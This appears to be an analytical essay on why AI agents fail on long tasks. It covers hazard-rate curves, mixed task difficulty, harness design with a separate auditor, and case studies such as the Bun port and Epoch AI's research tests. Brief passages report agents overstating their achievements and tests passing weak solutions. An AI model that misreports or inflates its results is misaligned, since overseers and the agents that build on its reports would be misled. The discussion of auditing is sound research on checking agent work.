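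The revision therefore raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The difference matters most when high reliability is needed. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard rate gives 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, but with *k* at 0.6 the tasks must be as short as about 40 seconds.

Neither figure is reliable. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve does, yet Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks. In METR's tests, the two curves were about equally good at predicting results they hadn't been fitted to.

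Newer models have lower hazard rates than older ones throughout a task, but much the same values of *k*. They may still have become better at repairing mistakes, because *k* alone can't show how much a model corrects itself. If an agent repaired half of its otherwise fatal mistakes, early and late alike, its hazard rate would halve at every point and *k* would stay the same.

### When easy and hard tasks are mixed

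A declining hazard rate can also appear when agents never correct their errors. Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human work, and that averaging over them would produce such a decline.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and any mistake fails the task. The agent has a constant hazard rate on each kind, with a half-life of four hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones. The last column shows the proportion by which the success rate drops when tasks become an hour longer.

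| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84.1% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 70.7% | 6.3% | 38.5% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 59.5% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 50.0% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 17% |

The agent's chance of failing in any given hour stays at 16% on easy tasks and 75% on hard ones. Across all tasks, it seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on, because most of the failures in the first hour are on hard tasks. By the fourth hour, almost every run still going is on an easy task.

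METR's results suggest that some real tasks are consistently harder for a model than others of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, it would pass six attempts in a row only 1.6% of the time. Much of the variation in its results therefore came from differences between tasks. Retrying or voting wouldn't help much with the third that it always failed.

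METR's data also can't show directly whether the hazard rate falls during a task, because they record whether an attempt succeeded but not when it went irretrievably wrong. The curves come from comparing short tasks with long ones, and the long tasks aren't longer versions of the short ones.

The average over all tasks may be a poor guide for a developer with one particular kind of job. In the example, a developer who thinks the declining failure rate shows that agents recover may expect an agent to do well on a long job after a good start. But if the job is hard, the good start was luck, and the agent still has a 75% chance of failing in the next hour.

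### How long runs go wrong

Researchers can learn more by reading what agents did during a run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and concludes that treating errors at each step as independent is a useful starting assumption but doesn't match what researchers observe. Failures cluster in several of the studies it cites.

The study *Strained Coherence* found that the records of coding agents show detectable signs of strain before a failure becomes visible. If the hazard rate were constant, nothing earlier in the run would affect the chance of failing next, so failure would come without warning. The signs could mean that small problems build up, or that some tasks are too hard for the agent from the beginning, which would be the mixed-difficulty effect again.

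Another study examined where agents fail on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Capable models often failed after finding the right part of the code, a pattern the researchers call coherence collapse. If every step were equally likely to fail, failures wouldn't cluster this way. But finding the code and changing it correctly are different skills, so the failures may cluster there because that is the hardest part of the task. A task can have one step with a 40% chance of failure and a hundred with almost none, as the puzzles in the voting experiments did.

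Vending-Bench is more informative because every run uses the same task. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. In Vending-Bench, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain why the same model does well in one run and badly in another.

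In Miranda's two-state chain, such a loop would be an off-track state with a recovery rate near zero. The meltdowns also fit the finding that accumulated mistakes can lead a model to make more mistakes, although the survey doesn't establish that this caused the meltdowns. Running out of context doesn't seem to be the reason, because the meltdowns showed no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

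Chen and colleagues conclude that long runs tend either to end well or to derail completely, and that researchers can't yet predict which. That describes Vending-Bench well, but a few studies are weak evidence for such a general claim. An agent that runs a business can have a poor month and continue, whereas most programming tests only record a pass or a fail.

Agents can also fail without any step becoming less accurate. The software around an agent often replaces old text with a summary to save space. This can protect the model from its earlier mistakes, but *Governance Decay*, a study cited in the survey, found that it can also erase safety rules given at the start of a task. A summary of what the agent needs for its current work may leave out a rule that hasn't come up yet.

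### The same model with different software

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model's tools, stores its notes and decides what text it receives. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) reports how much the choice of harness can affect success on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine command-line work with ordinary desktop programs. In the benchmark's official results, Claude Opus 4.7 generated one token at a time with both harnesses, but completed 41.2% of the tasks with one and 13.2% with the other.

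Ma and colleagues designed a harness that separates doing the work from judging it. In an ordinary harness, an agent may wrongly note that a subtask is finished and then build on that error. In theirs, a manager chooses the next subtask and defines what counts as finishing it. An executor starts with an empty context, receives the current record of the project and does the subtask. An auditor then examines the resulting files and programs but cannot change them, and the manager marks the subtask as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The system discards the executor's working text after each round.

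All three roles normally use the same language model. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the new harness produced these results:

| Test | Ordinary harness | Harness with separate auditing |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% |

The gain was not limited to one model. On part of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3%.

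The new harness cut the failure rate on WeaveBench from 48% to 19% with no change to the model. Many of the original failures therefore came from how the system handled the model's work and mistakes, and were avoidable even at the model's existing error rate. The harness introduced auditing, emptying the executor's context and dividing the task together, so the result doesn't show which change helped most. The approach also has limits, since Qwen 3.7-Plus still failed more than nine in ten tasks on OSWorld 2.0 with auditing.

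A time horizon therefore measures a model together with its harness. METR tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, but a better harness could still raise the result.

### Software projects with many checks

*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner (July 2026), describes one of the year's longest agent projects. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

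If the new version had a similar number of lines and no error could be repaired, a 50% chance of a faultless translation would require an error rate below one line in 770,000. Nothing in the project suggests that Claude writes code that reliably on the first attempt. But translation gives an agent unusually good opportunities to find and fix its mistakes. The old program already behaves as the new one should, so a developer can run both on the same input and compare the results. The Rust compiler also rejects many kinds of faulty code before the program runs.

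Translation also removes much of the need to look ahead. Bun's original developers had already decided how to divide it into parts and how those parts should work together. Many files can be translated separately, so by METR's definition the port was partly a large number of shorter tasks. The parts still had to fit together, and a supervising engineer could step in when they didn't.

Test results can overstate success. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a manual check of SWE-bench solutions that had passed. In about 33% of them, the bug report or its comments already contained the answer, and another 31% passed only because the tests were too weak. After the researchers removed both groups, the success rate of one leading system fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. Those results are from older systems, but the problem grows with the size of a project, because an agent can build on a bug that the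 tests don't cover.

### Research projects with fewer checks

Agents have done less well when the task is to find a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether agents could invent a method of training models as good as a recent one that people had developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

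The agents could get feedback by running experiments, but an experiment shows only whether an idea worked, not which idea to try next. The results don't show how much the agents lost through poor ideas and how much through faulty work on good ones. If the ideas were poor, a lower error rate per step would have helped little.

The agents' reports also overstated what they had achieved. In a longer project, the next agent might have taken such a report as fact. A separate auditor is meant to stop this kind of inherited error.

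Other results from the autumn show a similar difference between tasks with clear checks and tasks without them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

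Task length alone does not seem to explain these figures. A well-defined task of a few days can be easier for an agent than a less suitable one of a few hours.

METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument doesn't require a long chain of actions, so accumulated errors are unlikely to explain that shortfall.

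Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though the two in the title ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### What these projects can't separate

The Bun port is hard to explain if errors are permanent and multiply with every line, but much easier if a compiler, comparisons with the old program and an engineer can catch them before they do lasting damage. Still, the port doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone, and developers are more likely to write publicly about rewrites that worked than about ones they abandoned.

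Epoch's research test doesn't show that autoregressive generation caused the agents' failures either. The agents may have lacked relevant training examples, had too little money for experiments, or used a harness that let them rely on their own reports. A model that generated text in some other way could have had the same problems.

To isolate the effect of autoregression, one would have to compare two systems with the same training data, computing power, tools and supervision, only one of which writes token by token. Neither project included such a comparison. METR's time horizons don't provide one either, because they are measured on successive language models that differ in size, training and often harness.
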